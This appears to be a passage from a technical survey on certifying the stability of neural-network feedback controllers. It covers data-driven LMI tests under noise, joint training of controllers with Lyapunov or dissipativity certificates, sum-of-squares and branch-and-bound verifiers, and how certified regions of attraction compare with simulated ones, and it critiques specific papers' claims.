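Zhang and colleagues bound the noise energy by assuming $EQE^\top\prec R$, where $E$ is the matrix of noise vectors and $Q$ and $R$ are known positive definite matrices. The recorded next states are $X_+=AX_-+BU_-+E$, so each permitted $E$ corresponds to one possible plant. The S-procedure turns the decrease condition for all these plants into one LMI, with a single extra multiplier for the noise bound. The rank condition stays the same, but it no longer identifies a unique plant.

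Three recorded steps are enough for the pendulum, since $n+m=3$. The certified area is 1.760 without noise and 1.417 with $Q=I$ and $R=5\times10^{-7}I$, a loss of 20 per cent. A length error of 1 cm seems to reduce the area less, to 1.560 for the same network and nominal plant, but Zhang and colleagues don't list the first-layer limits behind their figures.

Part of the 20 per cent may be avoidable. The printed LMI contains an identity block that also allows errors in the matrix $X_-$ of current states, which is exact in the noise model. For $Q=I$ these errors can have a norm of up to 1, comparable to the size of the certified region. Multiplying both $Q$ and $R$ by a million leaves the noise model unchanged but makes the bound on the errors in $X_-$ a thousand times smaller, which cannot shrink the certified region and may enlarge it.

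The theorem also fixes the recording length at $n+m$ steps, so an engineer can't average out noise by adding steps to the same LMI. The engineer can try several short recordings and keep the largest region, because each successful test is a proof by itself as long as its noise bound holds.

### When the noise bound is wrong

Recorded data can show that an assumed noise bound is too small, but cannot confirm that it is large enough. Suppose the engineer in the scalar example assumes errors of at most 0.02 and uses only the second step, where the actual error was 0.036. The values of $a$ consistent with that step run from 1.081 to 1.166, which excludes the true value. The analysis would certify starting states up to 6.0, although those beyond 5.0 diverge. Including the first step would reveal the mistake, because under the same bound it requires $a$ to be at least 1.212, which is outside that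 range.

The pendulum example assumes very little noise. The root of the summed squares of the angular velocity errors over all three steps must be below 0.0007 rad/s. On a real pendulum, gravity alone can break this bound, because the difference between $\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ changes the velocity by that much in one step from an angle of 0.22 rad (13 degrees). A recording from larger angles would need a looser noise bound, and even then the certificate would cover only linear plants.

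Sensors cause further errors. The method needs measurements of every state, but many pendulums have only an angle sensor. If the velocity is computed from two angles measured 0.02 seconds apart, and each angle is off by 0.0001 rad, the velocity can be off by up to 0.01 rad/s, fourteen times the permitted total. Each sensor error also enters the data twice, in the next state of one step and the current state of the following step, but the noise model includes only the first.

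Averaging can reduce random errors. *Learning Controllers from Data via Approximate Nonlinearity Cancellation* (2022) repeated an experiment 100 times with the same inputs and averaged the recordings. This made the certified invariant set much larger, but the guarantee held only with a certain probability, because the averaged error can still be large by chance.

Zhang and colleagues also include noise only in the recorded data, and they prove convergence for the loop without noise. If the disturbance continues after the recording, the state may settle away from the equilibrium. In the scalar loop, a constant disturbance of 0.05 makes the state settle at about 0.06.

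### Collecting data before there is a certificate

The recording has to come from an uncertified loop or from the plant without its controller. For the pendulum the risk is small, because three steps take only 0.06 seconds. In the low-friction model, an uncontrolled fall grows by about 26 per cent in that time. But the states barely change in such a short recording, so the recorded pairs are nearly parallel unless the engineer varies the commands.

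Larger states give more information per measurement but are also more dangerous. In the scalar loop, a step from $x=4$ determines $a$ to within 0.0125, four times as precisely as a step from $x=1$. But before any data are available, the engineer can't know whether the loop recovers from $x=4$.

Extending the region in stages is safer. The first recording certifies states up to 4.34. A second experiment can then start at 4, and even with an error of 0.05 the next state stays below 4. The new measurement raises the certified limit to at least 4.44 for any noise within its bound. No proof covers the starting state of the first recording, so it should be close to the equilibrium.

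### Unknown nonlinear plants

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) drops the assumption of linearity but requires a list of functions that may appear in the plant's equations. For a pendulum, the list contains the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque. The data then determine the coefficients of these functions up to a bounded error.

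One approach trains a controller and a neural Lyapunov function together, rather than testing a given network. The solver dReal then searches the domain for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. These conditions include a margin that covers every plant consistent with the data. If dReal finds a violating state, that state is added to the training set and training continues. If it proves that there are none, the conditions hold throughout the domain except in a small ball around the equilibrium, where the margins are too small for the solver. A semidefinite program supplies a quadratic Lyapunov function for that ball.

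A pendulum controller was certified from 50 samples with errors of up to 0.01 in the measured rates of change. The verified domain includes angles of up to 3.14 rad, but the guaranteed region of attraction is only a level set inside it. The proof has a gap near the equilibrium because its argument for a small ball there needs an upper bound on the curvature of the dynamics, which is estimated from sampled states. The computed safe radius is 0.21 and the ball's radius is only 0.05, so only a large error in the estimate would invalidate the argument.

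Hu, Liu and Wang also warn that more samples make the test more conservative, because their energy bound grows with the number of samples. But the error in the coefficients is the noise multiplied by a pseudoinverse of the data matrix, which shrinks at about the same rate if new samples cover the same range of states. The set of possible plants should stay roughly the same size, growing only when new samples carry little information, like the third step in the scalar example. Hu, Liu and Wang could still certify the pendulum with 1,000 samples.

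*k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses recorded data in place of a model for nonlinear plants. It writes the next state as a combination of recorded next states, with weights that depend on the current state, and applies this formula repeatedly to predict several steps ahead. The barrier certificate is a function that separates the states the loop can reach from unsafe ones, so it proves safety rather than convergence.

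Other methods use a grid of sampled states and a Lipschitz constant instead of a list of functions, as in the error check for approximate predictive controllers. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes safety controllers with deterministic guarantees of this kind. The Lipschitz constant replaces the noise bound as the assumption that finite data can refute but not prove. Almost all the studies of such controllers that the survey discusses also assume that sensors measure every state.

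## Controllers trained to satisfy a certificate

When a trained network fails a stability test, the engineer can't tell from the result how to change the weights. Several methods therefore search for the weights and the certificate together. This is harder than testing a finished network because the unknown weights multiply the unknown Lyapunov matrix, which makes the stability inequality nonlinear.

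### Why the joint search is not convex

The weights that stabilise a feedback loop don't always form a convex set, even when the network has only one neuron. For the plant $x(k+1)=1.2\,x(k)+u(k)$ with controller $u=c\tanh(wx)$, the weights $c=-1$, $w=1$ and the weights $c=1$, $w=-1$ both give $u=-\tanh(x)$, which stabilises the origin. Halfway between them both weights are zero, so the plant runs without control and the origin is unstable.

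Linear controllers have the same difficulty, but for them control engineers have long had a way around it. Consider the plant $x^+=u$ with two states and two commands, and the controllers $u=K_ax$ and $u=K_bx$ with

$$K_a=\begin{bmatrix}0&3\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad K_b=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Each brings every state to zero in two steps. Their average has eigenvalues ±1.5, so it makes the loop unstable.

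The Lyapunov condition $(A+BK)^\top P(A+BK)\prec P$ contains products of $K$ and $P$. With the new unknowns $Q=P^{-1}$ and $L=KQ$, it becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}Q&(AQ+BL)^\top\\AQ+BL&Q\end{bmatrix}\succ0,$$

which is linear in $Q$ and $L$. A solver finds both, and the controller is $K=LQ^{-1}$. In the example, $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ certifies $K_a$ and $Q=\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ certifies $K_b$. Averaging the two pairs $(Q,L)$ gives $Q=5.5\,I$ and a controller whose off-diagonal entries are 0.27 instead of 1.5. That controller is stable, as is any other average taken in the new variables.

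### Boxes of safe weights

The earliest methods for neural networks kept the problem nonconvex and searched for a solution in small steps, certifying each one. Kretchmar (2000), in *A Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning and Robust Control Theory*, motivates this approach by noting that a controller learning to fly helicopters by trial and error might crash tens of thousands of them before it finds a stable strategy. Kretchmar, Young and colleagues (2001), in *Robust reinforcement learning control*, replaced the network's nonlinear and time-varying parts with uncertain blocks so that the stability proof also holds during training.

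The group's talk slides (Anderson, Young and colleagues, *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*) show the procedure. The network works in parallel with a conventional controller. One IQC describes tanh by its symmetry and slope, and another describes the changing weights by limits on how far and how fast they may move. The limit on distance defines a box around the current weights. The network learns freely inside the box until the weights reach an edge, and the computer then looks for a new box around the new weights.

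Suppose a conventional controller has already reduced the plant to $x^+=0.5x+u$, and the network adds $u=c\tanh(wx)$. When $cw$ is negative, each step multiplies the state by a factor between $0.5+cw$ and 0.5, so the loop is stable while $cw>-1.5$. Starting from $c=-0.5$, $w=1$, each weight may move by up to 0.5, which defines a box of allowed weights. If learning moves the weights to $c=-0.9$, $w=1.4$, the next box allows changes of only 0.1. The boxes shrink as the weights approach the limit of stability, and each one requires another stability analysis. Knight (2008) uses a bias term that reduces the number of these analyses.

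On a simulated distillation column, where the two controls interact strongly, Anderson and colleagues compared three controllers on a plant that differed from the design model. The sum of squared errors was 0.646 for the nominal controller, 0.286 for a fixed robust controller, and 0.243 for the robust controller with certified learning. The robust design more than halved the error, and learning then cut the remaining error by 15 per cent. Unconstrained learning went through periods of instability before eventually performing equally well, so the constraint did not worsen final performance on this plant.

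*Robust Reinforcement Learning Control Using Integral Quadratic Constraints for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Anderson, Young and colleagues, 2007) extended the approach to networks with memory. The stability conditions were still nonconvex, so each update had to keep the weights within a box around their previous values.

### Imitation with a certified region

*Imitation Learning with Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Yin, Seiler and colleagues, 2020) adapts the linear change of variables to feedforward networks. The method trains a network to copy an expert controller, such as a predictive controller, while enlarging the ellipsoid in which the copy is provably stable. The ellipsoid must also lie within given limits on the state. The plant is linear and exactly known.

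They begin with a loop transformation, which recentres each neuron's sector. A neuron with the local sector $[\alpha,\beta]$ can be written as

$$w=\tfrac12(\alpha+\beta)\,v+\tfrac12(\beta-\alpha)\,z,\qquad|z|\le|v|.$$

For tanh with $|v|\le2$ this is $w=0.741v+0.259z$. The term in $v$ is linear, so it can move into the network's matrix, which becomes $\tilde N$. What remains of the neuron is $z$, with the simple constraint $v^2-z^2\ge0$. The decrease condition is then

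$$G^\top\begin{bmatrix}P&0\\0&\Lambda\end{bmatrix}G\prec\begin{bmatrix}P&0\\0&\Lambda\end{bmatrix},\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}A+B\tilde N_{ux}&B\tilde N_{uz}\\\tilde N_{vx}&\tilde N_{vz}\end{bmatrix},$$

where $G$ maps $(x,z)$ to $(x^+,v)$. This has the same form as the condition for a linear controller, with $\Lambda$ as part of the Lyapunov matrix. The same substitution, $Q=\mathrm{diag}(P^{-1},\Lambda^{-1})$ and $L=\tilde NQ$, makes it linear.

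However, $LQ^{-1}$ usually doesn't correspond to a feedforward network, whose matrix must contain zeros wherever there is no connection. The sectors also depend on the weights through interval propagation. Yin and colleagues therefore keep the real weights $N$ as separate unknowns and require

$$f(N)\,Q=L,$$

where $f$ turns the real weights into the transformed ones. The training problem is to minimise the imitation error, multiplied by $\eta_1$, minus $\eta_2\log\det Q_1$, where $Q_1=P^{-1}$. A larger $\eta_2$ puts more emphasis on the size of the ellipsoid.

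An alternating algorithm handles the two sets of unknowns in turn:

1. Gradient descent changes $N$ to lower the imitation error and the violation of $f(N)Q=L$.
2. A semidefinite program changes $Q$ and $L$ to enlarge the ellipsoid and lower the same violation, subject to the stability condition.
3. The algorithm adds the remaining violation to a running total, which increases the pressure to remove it in the next round.

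The algorithm may stop at a local optimum or fail to converge. If its solution satisfies the equation exactly, the final network has a valid certificate.

### The measured trade and the remaining gap

For the lane-keeping car, Yin and colleagues trained networks with two layers of 10 tanh neurons to imitate a predictive controller. Raising $\eta_2$ from 100 to 500 increased $\det Q_1$ from 543 to 663. The ellipsoid's volume is proportional to the square root of this determinant, so it grew by about 10 per cent, or 2.5 per cent per axis. The network with the smaller ellipsoid followed the expert's simulated trajectories more closely, but Yin and colleagues show this only in plots and report no imitation errors. No ellipsoid within the state limits can have a determinant above 2,500, so the two certified regions reach 47 and 51 per cent of the largest possible volume.

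A second example uses a model of a small-scale aircraft. Both trained networks have larger certified ellipses than the linear expert they imitate, which means that more trajectories provably respect the state limits. The larger ellipses provide little information about convergence, because the model as printed is stable without any control and its oscillations shrink by about 7 per cent per step. The state limits also allow an angle of attack of 2 rad, or 115 degrees, where no linear aircraft model is accurate. The pendulum example has the same weakness, because it allows angles up to 2.5 rad, where the linear model overstates the gravitational torque by a factor of more than four.

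A more serious problem is that the reported runs ended before the equation linking weights and certificate held. The difference between $f(N)$ and $LQ^{-1}$ had a norm of 0.17 for the pendulum and 0.14 and 0.08 for the two car controllers. The solver's certificate applies to $LQ^{-1}$, but the deployed controller uses $N$. In the loop $x^+=1.2x+u$, for example, a certified gain of −0.3 shrinks the state by 10 per cent per step, but a gain that differs from it by 0.17 can let the state grow by 7 per cent. The weights are fixed after training, so it is easy to check them with the ordinary convex test. Yin and colleagues don't describe such a check, and without it the plotted regions are not proven for the trained networks.

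### Controllers with memory

All these controllers take the full state as input. If a pendulum has only an angle sensor, its controller must infer the velocity from past angles, which requires memory. Gu, Yin and colleagues (2021) train recurrent networks for such plants in *Recurrent Neural Network Controllers Synthesis with Stability Guarantees for Partially Observed Systems*.

The substitution $L=KQ$ no longer works, because the controller receives $y=Cx$. The solver would return a matrix in place of $KC$, and that matrix might use states the sensors don't measure. Gu and colleagues leave the weights as they are and replace the inverse matrices in the stability condition. For any fixed $\bar P$,

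$$Q^{-1}\succeq2\bar P-\bar PQ\bar P.$$

In the scalar case, this means that the curve $1/q$ lies above its tangent at $q=1/\bar p$. Replacing the curve with the tangent makes the condition linear in $Q$ and in the weights. It also makes the condition stricter, so any controller that satisfies it is still certified.

The drawback is that the certified set depends on $\bar P$, for which Gu and colleagues use the previous certificate. In the example with $K_a$ and $K_b$, one update from $K_a$ with the certificate $Q=\mathrm{diag}(10,1)$ can reach only controllers whose lower-left entry is below about 0.63, so it cannot reach $K_b$, whose entry is 3. The next update uses a new tangent and can go further.

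Training alternates between a policy-gradient step, which may leave the certified set, and a projection, which finds the nearest certified weights by solving a semidefinite program. The program replaces a nonlinear term in the certificate condition with its tangent at the previous certificate. The term and its tangent are equal at that point, so the previous controller always satisfies the new condition. The projection therefore always has a solution if training starts from a certified controller.

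Gu and colleagues tested controllers with 16 memory states and 16 tanh neurons on six problems, including pendulums, the lane-keeping car and a linear model of the 39-bus power grid. The trajectories under these controllers converged in all six problems. Policy gradient without projection produced diverging trajectories in five. Gu and colleagues say the car was the exception because it is stable without control. But the model they print is not stable without control, since a car that points slightly away from the lane and doesn't steer drives off in a straight line.

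The comparison also favours the paper's method, because the projection uses the plant model and plain policy gradient doesn't. On three of the problems, training reached its best reward after a single update, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the model. A linear controller designed from the same model might have done as well, but the paper doesn't include one.

For the pendulums, the guarantee is also weaker than the term "exponential stability" suggests. The theorem bounds the state by a constant times $\rho^k$ after $k$ steps. Four problems use $\rho=0.98$, but the two pendulums use $\rho=1$, so the bound never shrinks and proves only that the state stays bounded, not that it converges. The test for the nonlinear pendulum also assumes angles within 1.4 rad but includes no condition to guarantee that they stay in that range.

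### What dissipativity guarantees

Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Synthesizing Neural Network Controllers with Closed-Loop Dissipativity Guarantees*, certify a broader property. A loop with disturbance $d$ and output $e$ is dissipative if some nonnegative function $S$ of its state satisfies

$$S(x(T))-S(x(0))\le\int_0^Ts(d,e)\,dt\quad\text{for every }T\ge0.$$

$S$ is the storage function and $s$ the supply rate. As with energy in a circuit, the stored amount can't grow by more than is supplied from outside. The choice of $s$ determines which property this condition proves. The supply rate $\gamma^2|d|^2-|e|^2$ gives a gain of at most $\gamma$ from the disturbance $d$ to the output $e$. The supply rate $d^\top e$ gives passivity, which is useful for connecting systems because a feedback loop of two passive systems is also passive. With $s=0$, the storage function can never grow.

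For the loop $\dot x=-x+d$ with output $e=x$, take $S=x^2$. Then

$$\dot S=-2x^2+2xd=d^2-x^2-(x-d)^2\le d^2-e^2,$$

so the gain is at most 1.

Junnarkar and colleagues train a recurrent implicit network, which has much the same structure as a REN, to control a plant that may include an uncertain block described by an IQC. They make the joint search linear with a change of variables that Scherer and colleagues introduced in 1997 for linear controllers with memory. The new unknowns are one block of $P$, the matching block of $P^{-1}$, and products of these blocks with the weights. The controller must have as many states as the plant. Under that condition, the linear test has a solution exactly when some controller and quadratic storage function pass the original test, so unlike the tangent method, it excludes no solutions.

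The nearest certified point in the new variables need not be the nearest in the weights, so enforcing the certificate takes up to three steps:

1. After each reinforcement-learning update, a semidefinite program looks for a certificate for the new weights. If it finds one, the weights stay as they are.
2. If it finds none, a second program finds a nearby certified point in the new variables. The algorithm takes only $P$ and $\Lambda$ from this point.
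3. With $P$ and $\Lambda$ fixed, the original condition is convex in the weights, and a third program finds the certified weights nearest to the updated ones.

The second program accepts a point slightly further away than the nearest, for example by 10 per cent, because the nearest point often leads to matrices that are hard to invert accurately.

### Rewards with and without the certificate

Junnarkar and colleagues compared their certified networks with linear controllers that satisfy the same certificate and with uncertified networks. They trained each type three times.

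On a pendulum with only an angle sensor, where the cost was the squared torque, the certified network's cost was a tenth of the linear controller's. The networks without a certificate quickly reached a cost near zero by learning to apply no torque and letting the pendulum fall. The cost encouraged this because the episode ended, with no further cost added, once the pendulum had fallen far enough. Their low cost therefore doesn't show how much performance is lost by requiring a certificate.

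The comparison with the linear controller is fairer, but the certificate in this example is weak. With a supply rate of zero, it proves that the storage function never grows, but not that the pendulum reaches the upright position. Saving torque favors a slow return, and the certified network did take longer than the linear controller in simulation. Requiring a decay rate, such as the $\rho=0.98$ of Gu and colleagues, would limit how slow the return can be.

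The other example is the cart with a flexible rod. The certificate guarantees a gain of at most 0.99 from a disturbance force to the state of a rigid-rod model. The certified network earned clearly more reward than the linear controller and almost as much as an uncertified network of the same type. An ordinary uncertified feedforward network earned the most, but neither uncertified network stabilised the cart. Half of the maximum reward is for using little force, so a controller that does nothing receives all of that half.

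Junnarkar and colleagues included an uncertain block with a gain of at most 0.1 in the rigid model, so that the resulting set of models would contain the flexible rod. The guarantee would then cover the flexible rod, which the stability-margin certificate for the same cart didn't. But with the printed parameters, and assuming the undefined mass $m_r$ is the mass at the tip, the required gain peaks at 0.11 at the rod's resonance, about 244 rad/s, so the flexible rod lies just outside the set. A slightly higher gain limit would extend the guarantee to the rod if the controller still passed the test.

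### The cost in computation

Each projection solves semidefinite programs that grow with the number of neurons and states. Junnarkar and colleagues estimate that the computation grows with the sixth power of the total number of neurons and states, so doubling both takes 64 times as long. Gu and colleagues' estimate implies the same growth, though their runs, with a total of 32 neurons and memory states, finished in tens of minutes on a 36-core machine. The deployed controller doesn't solve these programs. Simulating 500 steps took about 0.012 seconds with Yin and colleagues' car networks, compared with 0.38 seconds with the predictive controller that the networks imitate.

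Projecting less often saves time. These are the average costs for the pendulum, scaled so that 1 is the worst possible:

| Setting | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons: 8, 16, 32 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Updates per projection: 1, 5, 20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

The standard settings, 16 neurons and a projection after every update, appear in both rows with costs of 0.05 and 0.02, so differences of 0.03 are within the noise. Projecting after every fifth update seems to do no harm, but projecting only after every twentieth worsens performance. Surprisingly, the largest network did worst, because its training became unstable. At this scale, the difficulty of training limited performance more than the number of neurons did.

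Junnarkar and colleagues also tried replacing the projection with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that must be negative semidefinite, which avoids solving semidefinite programs. On the pendulum, this worked as well as projection. On the cart, a penalty strong enough to produce a certified controller kept the weights close to the initial linear controller, and the reward was about a quarter of the reward with projection. With weaker penalties, the reward rose but the final controller failed the test. The paper also mentions barrier functions, which grow without limit as the weights approach the edge of the certified set and so turn the constrained training problem into an unconstrained one.

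### Which controllers the guarantee covers

Imitation learning from recorded data never runs the intermediate networks, so only the final network needs a certificate. Reinforcement learning in a simulator also needs a certificate only for the final network. Junnarkar and colleagues can therefore skip projections during training, as long as they project once before deployment.

When learning takes place on the real plant, every intermediate controller acts on it. Gu and colleagues' projection certifies each controller only on the assumption that its weights stay fixed, so switching between two certified controllers during a run can still destabilise the plant. For example, alternating between $K_a$ and $K_b$ from the start of this section multiplies the second state by nine every two steps, although each controller alone brings it to zero. This can't happen if the engineer changes the weights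 only between runs and starts each run afresh. Changing them safely during a run requires either one Lyapunov function for all the controllers, as under Jin and Lavaei's gradient limits, or a limit on how fast the weights change, as in the work of Kretchmar and colleagues.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 mostly avoid solving a semidefinite program after every training update. R2DN networks are contracting for every choice of weights, so training needs no projection. Hu, Liu and Wang instead train on states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak also train on violations, then run a final check by branch and bound. Training on violations restricts the network less, but the proof covers only the final controller, so training has to use simulation or recorded data.

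## Certified and simulated regions of attraction compared

A certified region leaves out some starting states from which the loop converges. For most loops with more than two or three state variables, nobody can compute the true region of attraction, so engineers estimate it by simulation and compare the estimate with the certified region to judge how much is left out. Two certified regions for the same controller can differ in area by a factor of fifty, so a small one may reflect the method of proof rather than the controller.

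### What a simulated region is

The usual way to estimate the volume of a region of attraction is to draw starting states at random from a box, simulate each for a fixed time, and count the runs that end close to the equilibrium. The estimate is the fraction of such runs multiplied by the volume of the box. This works badly when the region fills little of the box, as often happens in higher dimensions. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, report that their final region for a cart-pole with four state variables filled less than 1 per cent of the training box.

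Random starts can also miss a wide failing region. If a million random starts from a set all converge, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that less than about three millionths of the set's volume fails. Li and colleagues simulated a quadrotor with twelve states from more than a million random starts, and every run converged. But in twelve dimensions, a box one third as wide as another in every direction has only about two millionths of its volume, so the runs could all have missed a failing region of that width.

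Short runs can make a diverging trajectory look harmless or a converging one look like a failure. In the loop $x(k+1)=1.1x(k)-0.5\tanh(x(k))$, whose region of attraction ends just short of 5, a run from 4.99 has only reached 4.94 after twenty steps. Longer runs limit these errors to starting points closer to the boundary but don't eliminate them. For continuous-time simulations, Li and colleagues warn that a large time step can also make convergent trajectories look as if they don't converge.

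Ending a simulation near the equilibrium does not prove that the trajectory will converge. If the simulated state has entered a certified ellipse, the certificate guarantees convergence from there. Even a small ellipse can therefore be used to confirm convergence from individual starting states outside it, up to the numerical error of the simulation.

Another common plot shows the states at which the Lyapunov function $V$ decreases. Hu, Liu and Wang computed this set numerically for a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The set was larger than any level set of $V$ that fits inside their verified domain, and they take this as a sign that the true region of attraction exceeds the guaranteed one. It probably does, but the plot can't show by how much, because $V$ can decrease at a state whose trajectory later diverges, as it did for the one-neuron pendulum started at 1.3 rad.

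### Measures of size

Papers compare regions by area or volume, or by how far they extend along one axis. The same stretch along every axis produces a larger volume ratio in higher dimensions. A volume ratio of 64 means a stretch of 8 per axis in two dimensions, but only 2 per axis in six.

For a controller with memory, the result also depends on whether a paper reports the slice of the region at zero memory or the larger projection onto the plant's states. The projection is the right measure only if the engineer sets the memory to a suitable value before each run.

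Some true regions have infinite area, so the ratio depends on the box in which the authors measure it. The pendulum in the earlier section comes close to this case.

### Where the pendulum's certificate falls short

In the pendulum example of Yin and colleagues, the motor is too weak to overcome gravity beyond about 1.26 rad, so no controller can recover the pendulum from rest there. Friction is too strong for it to fall and swing up on the other side. The certificate assumes $|\theta|\le0.73$, so for starts at rest it covers less than 58 per cent of the range of angles from which recovery is physically possible.

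Part of this loss comes from the bound on the plant's nonlinearity. The sector for $q=\theta-\sin\theta$ includes $q=0$, so the proof must also hold for a pendulum on which gravity exerts a torque of $0.736\,\theta$ Nm. The motor is limited to 0.7 Nm and cannot overcome that torque beyond 0.95 rad. No certificate that bounds gravity this way can therefore include a start at rest beyond 0.95 rad, regardless of the network or the width of the box. The box then lowers the limit to 0.73 rad.

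The ellipse costs more, because its tilt makes it cover even less at rest than the box allows. In the linear model, some controller can recover every state with

$$|\theta+0.068\,\omega|<0.95,$$

which is a slanted band of unlimited length. It includes a lean of 1.5 rad if the pendulum is swinging back at 10 rad/s. An ellipse can cover only a short piece of such a band. In higher dimensions the shape matters even when the true region is a plain box, because the largest ellipsoid in a box fills 79 per cent of it in two dimensions, 8 per cent in six and 0.03 per cent in twelve.

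The bounds on the neurons and on the motor's saturation account for the rest. Their share depends on the weights, which Yin and colleagues don't print. For the lane-keeping car, adding slope information about the neurons enlarged the certified volume by a factor of 1.85, so the sector bounds alone had reduced it by at least that factor. Newer verifiers allow a cleaner measurement, which keeps the controller and $V$ fixed and replaces only the bounds with the exact functions.

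### Sum-of-squares certificates

In *Stability of Non-linear Neural Feedback Loops using Sum of Squares*, Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022) require neither an ellipsoidal region nor a linear plant. They let $V$ be a polynomial, for example of degree four, and prove that polynomials are nonnegative by writing them as sums of squares. A polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it equals $m^\top Qm$, where $m$ lists monomials such as $x_1$ and $x_1x_2$ and $Q$ is positive semidefinite. Finding $Q$ is a semidefinite program.

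For a plant $\dot x=f(x,u)$ the decrease condition becomes

$$-\nabla V^\top f-\sum_kp_kd_k-\sum_jt_jh_j-\sum_is_ig_i\ \text{ is a sum of squares.}$$

The inequalities $d_k\ge0$ describe the region under test, and the constraints $h_j=0$ and $g_i\ge0$ describe the neurons. The method is the S-procedure with polynomial multipliers, where the $p_k$ and $s_i$ must be sums of squares and the $t_j$ can be any polynomials. Once the program has found $V$, a second program finds the largest level set of $V$ inside the region.

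Treating $s=\sin\theta$ and $c=\cos\theta$ as extra states, with $\dot s=\omega c$, $\dot c=-\omega s$ and $s^2+c^2=1$, makes the pendulum dynamics polynomial, so the analysis does not need to bound the sine.

Their first example is a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches:

$$\dot z_1=z_2,\qquad\dot z_2=-z_1-z_2-z_1^3+u.$$

The controller has two layers of two ReLUs each. A degree-four $V$ proves global stability. When Newton and Papachristodoulou linearised the plant and put a sector bound on the cubic term, they could certify only a circle of radius 0.2.

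Degree four helps because, without control, the energy $\tfrac12z_2^2+\tfrac12z_1^2+\tfrac14z_1^4$ never increases, whereas every quadratic $V$ increases somewhere far from the origin, where the cubic force dominates. The radius of 0.2 is harder to explain. For the uncontrolled oscillator, a sector bound on the cube is enough to prove that a quadratic $V$ decreases for $|z_1|$ up to about 1.7. The sector bound alone therefore can't explain such a small circle, and the network or the setup of the comparison must also contribute.

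The drawback is the program's size, since every neuron counts as a variable. For two states and 64 neurons, a general polynomial of degree four needs a 2,278 by 2,278 matrix $Q$, compared with 66 by 66 for the LMI. Even with four neurons, the discrete-time Duffing problem was too large for a proof of global stability.

Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, attack the bounds on the neurons by changing the neurons. They replace tanh with

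$$\mathrm{Rtanh}(v)=\frac{4v}{v^2+4},$$

which satisfies the polynomial equation $w(v^2+4)=4v$ exactly and so needs no sector. They tested it on a pendulum with the same mass, length and friction as before, a torque limit of 1 Nm, and a network of five layers with five neurons each. With tanh and sector bounds the certified area was 0.94. With Rtanh in the same network it was 58.

The two areas behind this 62-fold gain come from different loops. Rtanh peaks at $v=2$ and then falls back towards zero, so neurons with large inputs respond much more weakly than tanh neurons would. In the loop $x(k+1)=1.2x(k)-\tanh(x(k))$, replacing tanh with Rtanh moves the end of the true region from about 5.0 to 4.0. Changing the activation function can therefore shrink the true region while enlarging the region that the method can certify. Both areas in the paper are certified estimates, although it describes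 the result as an increased region of attraction. It gives no areas for the simulated regions.

### Positive systems

Most of this analysis is unnecessary for a positive system, such as a chain of tanks, where states that start nonnegative stay nonnegative. If the controller's output $u$ satisfies $\sigma_1y\le u\le\sigma_2y$ for the measurement $y\ge0$, then $u=\sigma_2y$ is the worst case, because a larger input can only raise the states. The test in *Local Stability and Region of Attraction Analysis for Neural Network Feedback Systems* therefore checks only two matrices, requiring the loop to stay positive with slope $\sigma_1$ and to be stable with slope $\sigma_2$.

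Its example has two states, $y=x_1+x_2$, and an unstable plant. The test allows slopes between −3 and −1.276, and the trained network stays within them up to $y=12.2$. These are the resulting estimates along the second state's axis:

| Method | Largest $x_2$ with $x_1=0$ | Run time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints (Yin and colleagues) | 3.9 | 1.03 |
| Sector bound on the whole network | 5.1 | 0.0005 |
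| Quadratic $V$, level 32 | 9.0 | 5.45 |

The result in the last row isn't proven. Its algorithm checks that $V$ decreases at sampled points on the boundary of each ellipse. The ellipse at level 32 includes states with $x_1=16$, where $y$ is far beyond 12.2 and the sector bound no longer holds. By the paper's theorem, level 18.4 would be safe, because that ellipse keeps $y$ within 12.2. It reaches $x_2=6.8$, still well beyond the result from quadratic constraints. All the gains apply only to nonnegative states, whereas the older ellipse covers states of either sign.

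### Branch and bound

A more general way to avoid sectors is to bound the exact functions on small pieces of the state space. Suppose we want to show that the loop $x(k+1)=1.2x(k)-\tanh(x(k))$ shrinks every state in $[1,4]$, which requires $0.2x-\tanh(x)<0$. On the whole interval, the first term is at most 0.8 and tanh is at least 0.762, so the upper bound is 0.038, which is too large to prove this. If we split the interval at 2.5, the upper bounds are −0.26 on the left half and −0.19 on the right, so the claim holds on both.

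The verifier α,β-CROWN works on this principle, bounding many pieces in parallel on a graphics processor and splitting those it can't yet settle. It extends α-CROWN with terms (the β) that account for splits on individual neurons. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on its use in control.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, showed how to state the stability problem for such a tool. They choose a box $\mathcal B$ and a level $\rho$, and the verifier must prove for every state $x$ in the box that

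$$V(x)\ge\rho\quad\text{or}\quad\big(V(x^+)\le(1-\kappa)V(x)\ \text{ and }\ x^+\in\mathcal B\big).$$

The certified region is the part of the box where $V<\rho$. Bisection finds the largest $\rho$ that passes.

Earlier methods required $V$ to decrease in the whole box and then certified the largest level set that fits inside it. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with $x^+=0.9x$ in two dimensions, $V=|x|^2$ and the box $[-1,1]^2$. The old rule certifies the unit disc, while the new one certifies the entire box. The old rule failed altogether for a planar quadrotor. During training, a gradient search always found states in the box where $V$ did not decrease, because many of those states lay outside any region the controller could stabilise.

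Verifying the trained controllers took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for a quadrotor with six states, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that measures only lidar distances. The analysis of the lidar quadrotor has eight states because it includes the state estimation errors. In simulation, a pendulum controller that measured only the angle also brought the pendulum upright from many starting states outside the certified region.

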